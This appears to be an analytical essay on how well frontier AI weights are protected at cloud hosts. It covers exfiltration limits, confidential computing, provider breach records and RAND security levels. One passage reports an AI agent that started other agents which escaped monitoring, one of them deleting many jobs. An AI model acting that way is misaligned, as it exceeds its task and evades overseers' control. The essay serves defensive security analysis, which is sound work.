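In 2025, Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave its systems. It called the limits preliminary, and expected eventually to make them low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its system would struggle to copy the weights before being detected. It also saw an immediate benefit, because setting the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving.

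Later events suggest that this is difficult. thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that AI systems under test at Anthropic had unintended access to the open internet on 141,006 occasions. The company noticed this only during a review prompted by events at OpenAI. These were test environments, and no public account says that they held weights, but the unintended access is evidence that a well-resourced developer can be wrong about which of its machines can reach the internet.

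rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) described another gap, this time on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee gave an AI agent a task there, and the agent started others that also escaped the company's monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff found out. The missing monitoring covered AI agents and not network traffic, but a limit on outgoing data depends on similar attention.

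### Approval by two people

Under Anthropic's rule, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. A thief who tricked one administrator, as Storm-2949 did, would also have to trick or recruit the approver.

The rule applies to people who request access. Serving machines load the weights many times a day without human approval, so an intruder who can impersonate one avoids the rule. An intruder who controls the provider's control plane can also avoid it by granting permissions directly.

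Microsoft and Google also offer features that let customers approve or refuse a support engineer's request to see their data. These features help against a curious engineer, but they cover only access that goes through the official process. Approval by a second person also protects data only if that person understands what they are approving. Microsoft's digital escorts for the Defense Department often did not understand the commands they entered.

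### Dedicated machines

A developer can pay for machines that no other customer uses. This removes the danger from flaws like the one in Nvidia's container toolkit, and the extra cost may be small for a frontier model that fills whole machines anyway.

Dedicated hardware gives little protection against the provider's staff, or an intruder with their access, because the provider still installs and maintains the machines and runs the control plane.

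A separate cloud region goes further, because it can have its own staff, network and identity system. Anthropic's Claude Gov models, which it makes for national security work, run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) noted that all users of these models need security clearances. It also said that Anthropic did not monitor how they used the models, so the stronger isolation came with less visibility for the developer.

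### How confidential computing works for a served model

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while a machine is using them. The processor sets aside an isolated environment, often called an enclave, whose memory the operating system and the hypervisor cannot read. It also disables the debugging tools that an administrator could use to look inside.

The enclave can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. The signature comes from a key tied to the hardware. A developer can therefore check a machine in someone else's building before sending it anything secret. Based on the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, serving a model works like this:

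1. The developer and the provider agree on a small program, the loader, that will decrypt and run the model. Both read its source code. Each then builds the program separately and compares the results, to make sure that nobody has added anything.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage.
3. The provider's software starts the loader inside an enclave and passes it the encrypted file.
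4. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the loader and the software beneath it, and signs the result.
5. The enclave sends this attestation to the key server, together with a new public key that it has just created.
6. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software. If they match, it locks the decryption key with the enclave's public key, so that only that enclave can open it.
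7. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips.
8. Customers' questions go in and answers come out. The loader has no function that sends out the weights.

This would defeat the hypothetical intruder described earlier, who added a rogue machine to a provider's pool. The machine would fail the check in step 6 unless it ran the approved loader, and in that case the weights would stay inside the enclave, where the intruder could not read them.

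The AI chips make step 7 harder because they are separate devices from the main processor. Some have their own protected mode, in which they receive encrypted data and decrypt it only in their private memory. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) described Nvidia's H100 as the first graphics chip with such a mode. The main processor still handles the unencrypted weights before they reach the AI chip, so it needs its own enclave.

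A developer can attach a chip that has no protected mode to the enclave on the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warned that this does not fully protect the weights, because they travel to the chip unencrypted. Their analysis did not cover the links between AI chips, although a frontier model is spread across many chips that constantly exchange data.

They also covered only serving. During training the weights usually exist unencrypted outside any enclave, and an insecure backup from that period would defeat any later protection. Since most of Anthropic's computing goes to work other than serving customers, confidential serving would leave many copies unprotected. A developer could train inside an enclave, or destroy the unencrypted copies once it has prepared the model for serving, but either way it would lose direct access to its own weights.

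### Whom the developer still has to trust

Confidential computing shifts some of the developer's trust from the provider to other parties. The developer must trust the chip maker to design the hardware well and protect its signing keys, and must trust whoever writes the loader not to leave a flaw that lets an attacker in. The computer that builds the loader also becomes an attractive target.

Whoever runs the key server must also remove old loaders from the approved list. Otherwise, an attacker can start an outdated version and exploit a flaw that the developer has already fixed. Microsoft made a similar mistake when its systems kept accepting the 2016 signing key.

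NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* claims protection against anyone with privileged access to the host, storage or data centre through "normal platform control". The company does not claim it against a dishonest key-server administrator, physical attacks or side channels, which leak secrets through signs such as timing. NVIDIA still considers the protection strong enough to be useful outside the cloud, and has proposed that AI developers place their models on customers' premises and keep sole control of the weights.

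The gain is smaller if one company fills several of these roles. Amazon designs the Nitro system that isolates its customers' machines, and Amazon's hardware signs the attestations. Nitro Enclaves protect a developer from many of Amazon's employees, but the developer still depends on Amazon as a company. Amazon promises in its service terms that its operators have no access to data on Nitro machines, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the claims in 2023.

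On other clouds, Intel, AMD or Nvidia makes the hardware behind the attestations, so it would be harder for the provider to steal the weights alone. The provider may still supply software that runs inside the protected machine. Hazy Research concluded that customers are safe from the provider only if they can inspect that software or bring their own.

Anthropic's plans in June 2025 left more to the provider than the full design does. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) described a loader on a separate virtual machine that accepts only programs several engineers have reviewed. An intruder in the rest of Anthropic's serving software should then be unable to reach the weights. But not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing, and methods for sharing encrypted memory with them were not well established. Anthropic said it would rely on its computing providers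 for data centre and hypervisor security until that changed.

A malicious provider could have reached the weights even under Anthropic's planned design. Anthropic said the work was at an early stage and did not commit to a date. It has published nothing since that shows how much of Claude now runs under this design.

### What providers offer on AI chips

All three hyperscalers sell some form of confidential computing, but their offerings for AI chips are more limited than those for ordinary processors.

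| Provider | Protected environments | Use with AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nitro Enclaves, isolated parts of a rented machine | Enclaves cannot use AI chips directly; since 2025 customers can get an attestation of the software on a whole machine, including one with AI chips |
| Google | Confidential virtual machines and a service called Confidential Space | Offers a confidential machine with an Nvidia H100; uses protected environments with its own chips for its Private AI Compute service |
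| Microsoft | Confidential virtual machines | Has offered one with an Nvidia H100 since 2024 |

The confidential H100 machines from Google and Microsoft each had one chip at launch. An H100 has at most 94 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model would need more than 20 of them, and a half-terabyte version would need at least 6. Nvidia says its newer Vera Rubin systems extend the protection across a full rack of linked chips, which would suit frontier models much better. There is no public count of how many machines serving frontier models use these features.

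Google's Private AI Compute handles private requests to Google's own AI models. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, objects that outsiders can hardly verify Google's claims because the source code is closed and there is no program file to inspect, though Google had NCC Group assess the system. It is unclear whether a customer that rents Google's chips, such as Anthropic, can get the same protection.

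Developers also have a commercial reason to adopt the technology, since it lets them promise customers that nobody can read their requests. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argued that a thief would then have to break the same protections to steal the weights as to read users' requests, and that this is an important step towards SL5. The argument is reasonable for a model in use, provided the developer designs the system to protect the weights as well, because a system built only for users' privacy might let the provider read the weights.

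### Attacks by people who can touch the machines

In October 2025 university researchers showed that people with physical access to servers could defeat several of the main confidential computing systems. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing under $1,000 to recover secret keys from recent Intel and AMD servers. With those keys, an attacker could forge attestations, making an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The team also used forged attestations to get around the protections on Nvidia's AI chips. Another group, including researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device costing about $50 to defeat protections on Intel and AMD servers with older memory.

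Intel and AMD replied that the protections are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and Nvidia's documentation excludes them too. The Georgia Tech attack requires administrator-level control of the machine as well as physical access, so an outside hacker would find it hard to carry out, but a cloud provider's leadership has both.

If the key server checks only the attestation, a thief could also tamper with a server bought elsewhere, forge its attestation and request the key from outside the developer's data centre. A developer can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to machines on an approved list, but it would rely on the provider to identify those machines.

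RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need SL4 or SL5, and its requirements include protection against physical attack. Products whose makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models don't meet that requirement by themselves, so the developer still has to trust the provider's guards, cameras and locked racks. Confidential computing still makes theft harder, because an executive at the provider who wanted to steal the weights would need staff to tamper with hardware. Tampering is conspicuous, and more people might refuse to do it or report it.

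### What developers say they do

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its May 2025 report on ASL-3 said the limits on outgoing data and the two-person rule were part of more than 100 new controls. It also listed decoys, outside penetration testing and audits. Its next steps included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some controls did not yet apply everywhere.

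The February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls. The last column of the table below is an inference from how seven of them work, not something Anthropic has published.

| Control | Attack it hinders | If an intruder controls the provider's identity system or control plane |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying out several terabytes unnoticed | The intruder may be able to lift the limit |
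| Approval by a second employee | Misuse of one account | The intruder does not need to ask |
| Rules on where weights may be stored | Copying weights into outside storage | The intruder may be able to change the rule, which the cloud's own policy tools enforce |
| Requests accepted only from approved networks | Using a stolen login from elsewhere | The intruder may be able to start a machine inside an approved network |
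| Hourly login for powerful cloud accounts | Long use of a stolen session | The intruder can issue new tokens |
| Only approved software and approved devices | Malware on staff laptops, logins from unknown devices | The intruder does not need a laptop |

The other three controls are hardware login keys, network separation and central monitoring. Central monitoring could help against an intruder at the provider, but only if the provider's systems record the theft and pass the record on. Most of the ten controls would have made it harder to attack Capital One and Storm-2949's victim, since both attacks began with a weakness on the customer's side.

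Anthropic's February report says that defending against state hackers with novel methods, or against insiders who have access to the systems that process weights, would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". By August, according to rud.is, Anthropic was saying that no frontier developer met that standard. It expected the problem to grow as it added computing from providers that were, in the blogger's paraphrase, "at uneven security maturity", and it expected theft to become more attractive as other ways of copying a model's abilities became harder. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six.

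OpenAI gave its most specific account in June 2024, when it said that its research systems ran on Azure and used Microsoft's Entra ID to check identities. It also said that several people had to approve access to the storage that held research weights, and that outgoing traffic could go only to approved destinations. In July 2025 Mollema found that he could impersonate administrators in almost any organisation that used Entra ID. Several of the controls OpenAI had described relied on Microsoft, but his discovery doesn't show that OpenAI's weights were exposed, since the company may have had further protections or changed its design.

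In 2024, OpenAI also called for AI chips that would keep weights encrypted until an authorised chip loaded them. It has not said publicly how far its own hosts have adopted the idea.

The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, says that its Model Vault Encrypted service runs models in confidential virtual machines and uses a checking service run by Intel, so the cloud operator does not check its own machines. Cohere's *Security Model* lists side channels and "deep physical access to the hardware" among the remaining risks. xAI said in 2025 that its security was good enough to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. That claim was about xAI's own models, but xAI's security now also matters to Anthropic, which rents chips from xAI's parent company, SpaceX.

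| Statement | Does it name cloud hosts? | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No, it refers to "third-party partners" | Audits of the initial design and general security certificates; no detailed findings published |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes, as places where customers can use its models, but not in the part on weight security | None published |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Providers only in general terms, in rud.is' account | None requested by the body entitled to ask |
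| OpenAI, June 2024 | Yes, Microsoft | None published |
| Cohere, undated | Describes a cloud operator in general terms | Intel's service checks each machine's attestation |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission, can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. thezvi noted that the Trust had not done so for the August report, and thought it should at least do so for the next one. A reviewer with access to the unredacted text could see which controls have caveats, but would need the providers' cooperation to test the underlying machines.

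## What the records imply for developers' security levels

Anthropic and OpenAI have described their controls, but neither has published a test of how well those controls work on a cloud provider's machines. Outsiders judging a developer's security level therefore have to rely on the providers' incident records. A single well-known break-in or a clean record is usually weaker evidence about how secure a provider is than it appears, as a short calculation shows.

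### How far one incident should move an estimate

Suppose someone who hasn't yet looked at a provider's record thinks there is a 50% chance that the provider is weak against a capable state. Suppose also that, over some years, a weak provider has a 60% chance of a serious breach that becomes public, and a strong provider has a 20% chance. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

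In a group of 100 weak providers and 100 strong ones, 60 of the weak providers and 20 of the strong ones would have public breaches. If a provider has had a public breach, the chance that it is weak is therefore 60 out of 80, or 75%. The other 120 providers would have clean records, and 40 of them would be weak, so a clean record lowers the chance that a provider is weak from 50% to 33%.

If breaches happened just as often but only half became public, a known breach would be equally strong evidence of weak security, but a clean record would be much less reassuring. There would be public breaches at 30 weak providers and 10 strong ones, so a provider with a public breach would still have a 75% chance of being weak. But 70 weak providers and 90 strong ones would have clean records, so a provider with a clean record would still have a 44% chance of being weak.

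For operations by the most capable states, half is probably too high. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If only one breach in ten becomes public, a clean record lowers the estimate from 50% to 49%. Similarly, the absence of any known theft of frontier weights through a cloud provider is some evidence that criminals have not managed it, since they tend to sell, publish or demand money for what they steal, but it is almost no evidence about a state that wanted to use the weights quietly.

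A further breach at the same provider would raise the 75% to 90%, but only if its causes were unrelated to those of the earlier one. In Microsoft's two best-known breaches, Storm-0558 used a signing key that Microsoft had planned to retire in 2021, and Midnight Blizzard used an old test application with forgotten permissions. Both groups benefited from Microsoft's habit of leaving old keys and applications active, so treating the breaches as independent would overstate the evidence.

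The calculation is also about the company as a whole. An estimate of the weights' security should change less, because a breach of the corporate network may not reach the weights.

### Why the providers' records are hard to compare

The figures of 60% and 20% assume that every provider attracts the same attackers and notices them equally well. The table changes these assumptions one at a time, starting from 50% in each case.

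| Assumption | Chance of a public breach if weak | Chance of a public breach if strong | Estimate after a public breach | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every breach becomes public | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Half of breaches become public | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |
| One breach in ten becomes public | 6% | 2% | 75% | 49% |
| Spies attack this provider far more often | 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
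| Strong providers suffer breaches more often than assumed | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Weak providers notice 40% of their breaches, strong ones 80% | 24% | 16% | 60% | 48% |

Microsoft is the obvious candidate for the row about spies because it runs email for governments. Heavy attack raises the chance of a breach whether the defences are good or bad, so a breach at Microsoft is weaker evidence of poor defences than the same breach at a provider that spies mostly ignore. A heavily attacked provider with no reported breaches for years would have an impressive record, provided its breaches usually became public.

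RAND lists several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite having invested heavily in security. This is a reason to think that a strong provider's chance of a breach is higher than 20%. The higher that chance is, the weaker each breach is as evidence that a provider's security is poor.

Differences in detection also distort the comparison. An intrusion can be counted only if the provider or a customer notices it. Midnight Blizzard is on Microsoft's record because Microsoft found it, and a provider with poor monitoring might have had the same intrusion and a clean record. In the last row of the table, where weak providers miss more of their breaches, a public breach raises the estimate only to 60%, and the absence of one hardly changes it.

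Breaches at any provider are probably less likely to become public in any detail now that the Cyber Safety Review Board has lost its members. Brackett, writing for the Atlantic Council, wants Congress to bring the Board back with more staff and the power to compel evidence. If that raised the share of breaches that become public from a tenth to a half, a clean record would lower the estimate to 44% instead of 49%, a modest gain.

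Mandatory reporting might help less than it seems to. CIRCIA, a 2022 US law, was to create the country's first mandatory system for reporting incidents in critical infrastructure, but the government had delayed the final rule to May 2026, according to Brackett. Companies would report to officials, who would not have to tell the public.

On the simplest assumptions, the estimate is 75% for a provider with a public breach and 33% for one without. If Microsoft attracts far more spies, its estimate falls to 64%. If half of breaches stay secret, the estimate for a provider like Amazon, which has no known state intrusion, rises to 44%. Together, these corrections shrink the gap between Microsoft and Amazon from 42 percentage points to 20. The exact figures mean little, but each correction narrows the gap.

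### How quickly the evidence ages

A provider can improve after a breach. If a reform programme like Microsoft's has a 40% chance of turning a weak provider into a strong one, the probability that a publicly breached provider is weak falls from 75% to 45% after the reforms. That is almost the same as the 44% for a provider that had a clean record and changed nothing, assuming half of breaches stay secret. If the reforms have only a 10% chance of working, the probability falls only to about 68%.

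The choice between these figures depends on how much one trusts Microsoft's reports about its own progress. Researchers reported serious flaws in Entra ID and Cosmos DB in 2025, well after the reforms began, which is a reason to choose a figure below 40%. Operation Aurora came before Google's own reforms, so by the same reasoning it is almost irrelevant to Google's current security.

Old successes also become weaker evidence over time, because they show only that a provider's defences could beat the attackers of the time. According to Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, attackers have become much faster. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that the median time between the discovery of a flaw in the wild and a working attack has dropped to well below 24 hours. Microsoft expects known flaws to pile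 up for several years because repairs take longer than discovery, and it thinks well-funded attackers may be able to stockpile flaws nobody else knows about.

RAND defined its security levels by the attackers that a system can withstand, then listed measures that experts in 2024 thought sufficient. One measure for SL3 is to install critical security updates on production systems within seven days; the example for SL2 is 21 days. If attackers commonly have a working attack within a day, a system that follows the SL3 schedule could stay exposed for most of a week. This comparison is rough, because the time to a working attack is counted from discovery and the update deadline from the update's release. But a provider or developer that met RAND's list for a level in 2024 may no longer withstand the attackers that define that level.

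AI also blurs the boundaries between RAND's classes, which depend heavily on how many skilled people an operation has. Help Net Security reported that, in a test, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over an entire simulated company network through a chain of 32 steps. Models that anyone can download were about seven months behind at this kind of task. If that lag holds, a criminal group could soon do with a few people what RAND expected to require a much larger team.

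This evidence has limits. The test network had no defenders, and Microsoft sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about faster attackers. Microsoft also wrote that people still direct the most complex intrusions in most of the campaigns it observes, though it expects this to change soon. For now, a good record from 2022 or 2023 should count for less, but nobody can say how much less.

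### Which incidents contradict SL3 or SL4

RAND's classes describe operations, and a state's hackers can run a cheap one. Midnight Blizzard, which belongs to a Russian intelligence service, entered Microsoft's systems by guessing a password. RAND estimates the added cost of automated password guessing at no more than a few dollars per attack. It is therefore more useful to judge an incident by how many people and how much money the method needed than by who used it.

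Each class of attacker can, by definition, do everything that the weaker classes can, so a system that a lone professional can defeat fails at SL2 and at every level above it. If only a state could have carried out the attack, the system fails at SL4 but may still meet SL3.

The table applies this to weights protected only by the provider's identity system, so anyone with a token that the system accepts can read the files. The classes are inferences from the published methods, since nobody has published what the attacks cost.

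| Incident | Weakest class that could plausibly have done it | What it contradicts for such weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capital One, 2019 | A lone professional (SL2) | SL3 and SL4, since one person copied a customer's stored data with a machine's own login details |
| Storm-2949, 2026 | A criminal group (SL3) | SL3 and SL4, since a few tricked employees were enough to open the storage |
| Entra ID flaw, reported in 2025 | A criminal group with an exceptional researcher (SL3) | SL3 and SL4 until the repair in July 2025, although nobody is known to have misused it |
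| Storm-0940, 2026 | A criminal group, or a state (SL3 or SL4) | SL4, and perhaps SL3, if the weights shared a tenant with the backup application |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Probably a state (SL4) | SL4 for email; unknown for stored weights |
| Midnight Blizzard, 2023–2024 | A lone professional for the entry, a state for the rest | Neither directly, unless someone had emailed a working key |
| CosmosEscape, reported in 2025 | A specialist team (SL3) | Neither directly, because the databases are unsuitable for frontier weights |
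| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | An insider (SL3) | Neither directly, because he took documents |

The strongest evidence against SL3 comes from the Capital One and Storm-2949 attacks, in which the identity system worked as designed. Amazon has since made the Capital One method harder, but the Storm-2949 attack is recent, and Microsoft's incident responders see similar behaviour widely. According to Help Net Security, attackers collected more logins in 52.2% of the intrusions that began with a valid account, so one stolen login often leads to others with more permissions.

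The attacker class for Storm-0558 depends on how the attackers got the signing key, which Microsoft has never explained. RAND thinks only very well-resourced attackers could steal a secret that undermines a whole login system, which fits a state. But if the key had leaked onto Microsoft's corporate network, as Microsoft's leading theory holds, a dishonest engineer or a criminal with an engineer's account might have copied it too. In that case the incident would also count against SL3.

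RAND also lists incidents at Microsoft that needed fewer resources. In 2022 Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that included teenagers, stole source code from Microsoft. It also broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, through one of Okta's suppliers. RAND says this gave Lapsus$ access to 366 companies, though Okta later concluded that the group had actively entered only two customers' accounts. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an Azure access token that granted more permission than its creators intended. Anyone with the link could have opened the data, which included staff backups with passwords and keys and was 19 times the size of the 2-terabyte model described earlier. Neither Microsoft incident is known to have exposed a customer's weights, but both show that a hyperscaler can have weaknesses that attackers without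 a state's resources could exploit.

One breach doesn't prove that a system falls short of a security level. RAND says that an SL3 system can "likely" stop attackers of its class, and an SL4 system "most" standard state operations. If a system stops 95% of attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. States that attack a provider every year will probably succeed sometimes, even against SL4. A breach through a guessed password or a tricked employee is stronger evidence of a shortfall, because SL3 should routinely stop attackers who use such simple methods.

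Weights protected only by an identity system fall short of SL3 regardless of any incident, because an identity system is one layer of security and SL3 already requires two, though the incidents show why that requirement is sensible. RAND would also have reviewers test each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. By that rule, the Entra ID flaw would have counted against a developer that relied on Entra ID, even if its other layers would have held.

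No developer is known to rely on an identity system alone. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data and OpenAI's approved destinations add some protection, so the table is best read as a minimum. A developer that claims SL3 should be able to name a protection that would still work if its provider's identity system failed.

A claim of SL4 also faces a difficulty that doesn't depend on the provider's record. RAND wants hardware to limit all data leaving the protected machines to a small share of the weights' size each year, such as 5%. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3 kilobytes a second. At 4 bytes per token, the machines could send out about 800 tokens a second, enough for perhaps a few dozen simultaneous users. RAND called for more research on the right threshold, and a developer could serve more people from many separate installations, but a widely sold model could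 still hardly run under such a limit. Developers can make real progress towards SL4 for unreleased models, but a claim that a popular commercial model meets RAND's SL4 list as written would be hard to believe.

### What outsiders estimate for developers

Several people have estimated developers' levels, mostly on the basis of informal knowledge.

| Estimate | Level | Does it allow for cloud providers? |
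|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* supplement, on the position in December 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic at 2; Google perhaps at 3 | Hardly; the reasons concern the developers' own staff |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Most finishing SL2 and moving into SL3; perhaps a few starting on SL4; some much lower | No |
| Habryka, November 2025 | None given; Anthropic unlikely to withstand corporate spies at its hosts | Yes, this is his main point |
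| *Closing the AI Security Gap*, 2026 | Broadly SL3 | It rates the companies' overall security |

The oldest of these estimates is Dean's (2025) *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. Dean adapted RAND's scale so that a company meets a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping that level's class of attacker from stealing its weights within two months. He assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading company could interact with the weights in their daily work, and thought that this kept OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2. He expected them to stay there until 2026, because broad access was useful and security brought little commercial reward.

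Dean's forecast has held up reasonably well, although Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had reached a standard similar in aim to SL3, earlier than he expected. He also asked security professionals at workshops whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and found a strong consensus.

Lisa Thiergart gave her estimate in *Security*, a talk on 30 May 2025. She probably knows more about these companies than most outsiders because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, about 40 people from across the industry who want US developers to be able to adopt SL5 within three years. She stressed that the figures were her own and that no company had published its level. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated frontier AI companies as broadly equivalent to SL3.

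The estimates rise from about 2 to about 3 in less than two years. Some of this is probably progress, since Anthropic added many controls in that time, but some may come from raters using different standards. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about the details of SL3. At the top of the scale, some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A difference of half a level between two raters may therefore not reflect any difference in security.

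The larger problem is that the ratings mostly leave out the cloud providers. Dean saw restricting fast internet connections out of data centres as the main obstacle to level 3. He treated this as something the AI companies would do, although on rented machines it depends on the provider's network. Thiergart named the hyperscalers only as partners whose help developers would need for SL5. The exception is Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, which is entirely about the providers. RAND counts industrial espionage among the threats that SL3 should stop, so if Habryka is right, Anthropic would fall short of SL3 against its own hosts. However, a hyperscaler's leadership has far more resources than RAND's typical industrial spies and might belong in a higher class of attacker.

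A security rating that covers only the developer's offices, staff and software can be considerably too high. Suppose that a developer's own defences have a 70% chance of meeting SL3 and that its cloud provider's have an 80% chance. If the two are independent and the weights need both, the weights have a 56% chance of SL3 protection, so a rating of 70% would be 14 percentage points too high. A rating that already includes the provider needs no correction, but few raters say whether theirs does.

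Dean's forecast also leaves out insiders at cloud providers. For his scenario, he assumed that foreign agents had compromised about 0.5% of the key employees at the leading American company, a rate he based loosely on the Manhattan Project. If the same rate applied to 200 administrators at a cloud provider, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 63%. The rate may be too high for people whose jobs are less closely tied to AI. But a forecast that accounts for spies among a developer's staff should also account for the provider's staff, who may have access to the same machines.

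At SL4, a developer's security can depend mainly on its cloud provider. If half of breaches stay secret, a provider with a clean record still has an estimated 44% chance of being weak. A developer whose weights depend on that provider has at most a 56% chance of withstanding a capable state, even if its own defences are perfect. If it keeps copies at three such providers, and their weaknesses are independent, the chance that all three are strong is about 18%. These estimates start from an arbitrary 50% chance that a provider is weak, and a lower starting chance would give a better result. But a rater who puts a developer at SL4 must still believe that all of its hosts are strong, or that the weights would stay secure if a host's defences failed.

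### What outsiders estimate for the providers

Nobody appears to have published a RAND security level for Amazon, Google or Microsoft as hosts of other companies' weights. The closest thing is RAND's advice on cloud services, which at SL3 includes a network reserved for sensitive data. Read literally, that advice would put many widely sold models below SL3, because customers reach frontier models through ordinary commercial regions. This does not fit well with the ratings of "broadly SL3". RAND accepts that an organisation may meet the same goal by other means, but the developer must then show what those means are.

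The view that providers have better security than the AI companies they serve has some support. Dean thought Google might be a level above OpenAI and Anthropic because it was more established. His rating covered Google's own frontier weights, and customers' weights on Google's machines may be protected differently. Thiergart said most people look to Google as one of the leaders in security, but she said this while describing how one of its engineers had taken confidential chip documents.

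Some participants in online debates claim that Google defends itself better than governments do. One of them, who had worked there for about four years from 2014, said that its security had been impressive. This is some evidence, but employees see the controls and seldom hear about the intrusions that got past them. An early version of the safety framework from Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, was more cautious. It labelled the first step above standard industry practice as roughly RAND's level 3, which implies that standard practice was lower.

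If a provider is at level 3 and a developer is at level 2, the developer is the easier target, and the provider's record hardly affects how well the weights are protected. This was probably the usual situation in 2024. As the developer improves its own defences, the provider's weaknesses account for a growing share of the remaining risk, and incidents at the provider can begin to determine the developer's level.

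The order may be reversed at newer AI clouds with less mature security operations. Their public records are short, and probably fewer spies and researchers have tried to break into their systems. Someone who started with a 50% estimate for such a company would have little reason to change it, and a developer that hosts weights there would need to see the company's own evidence.
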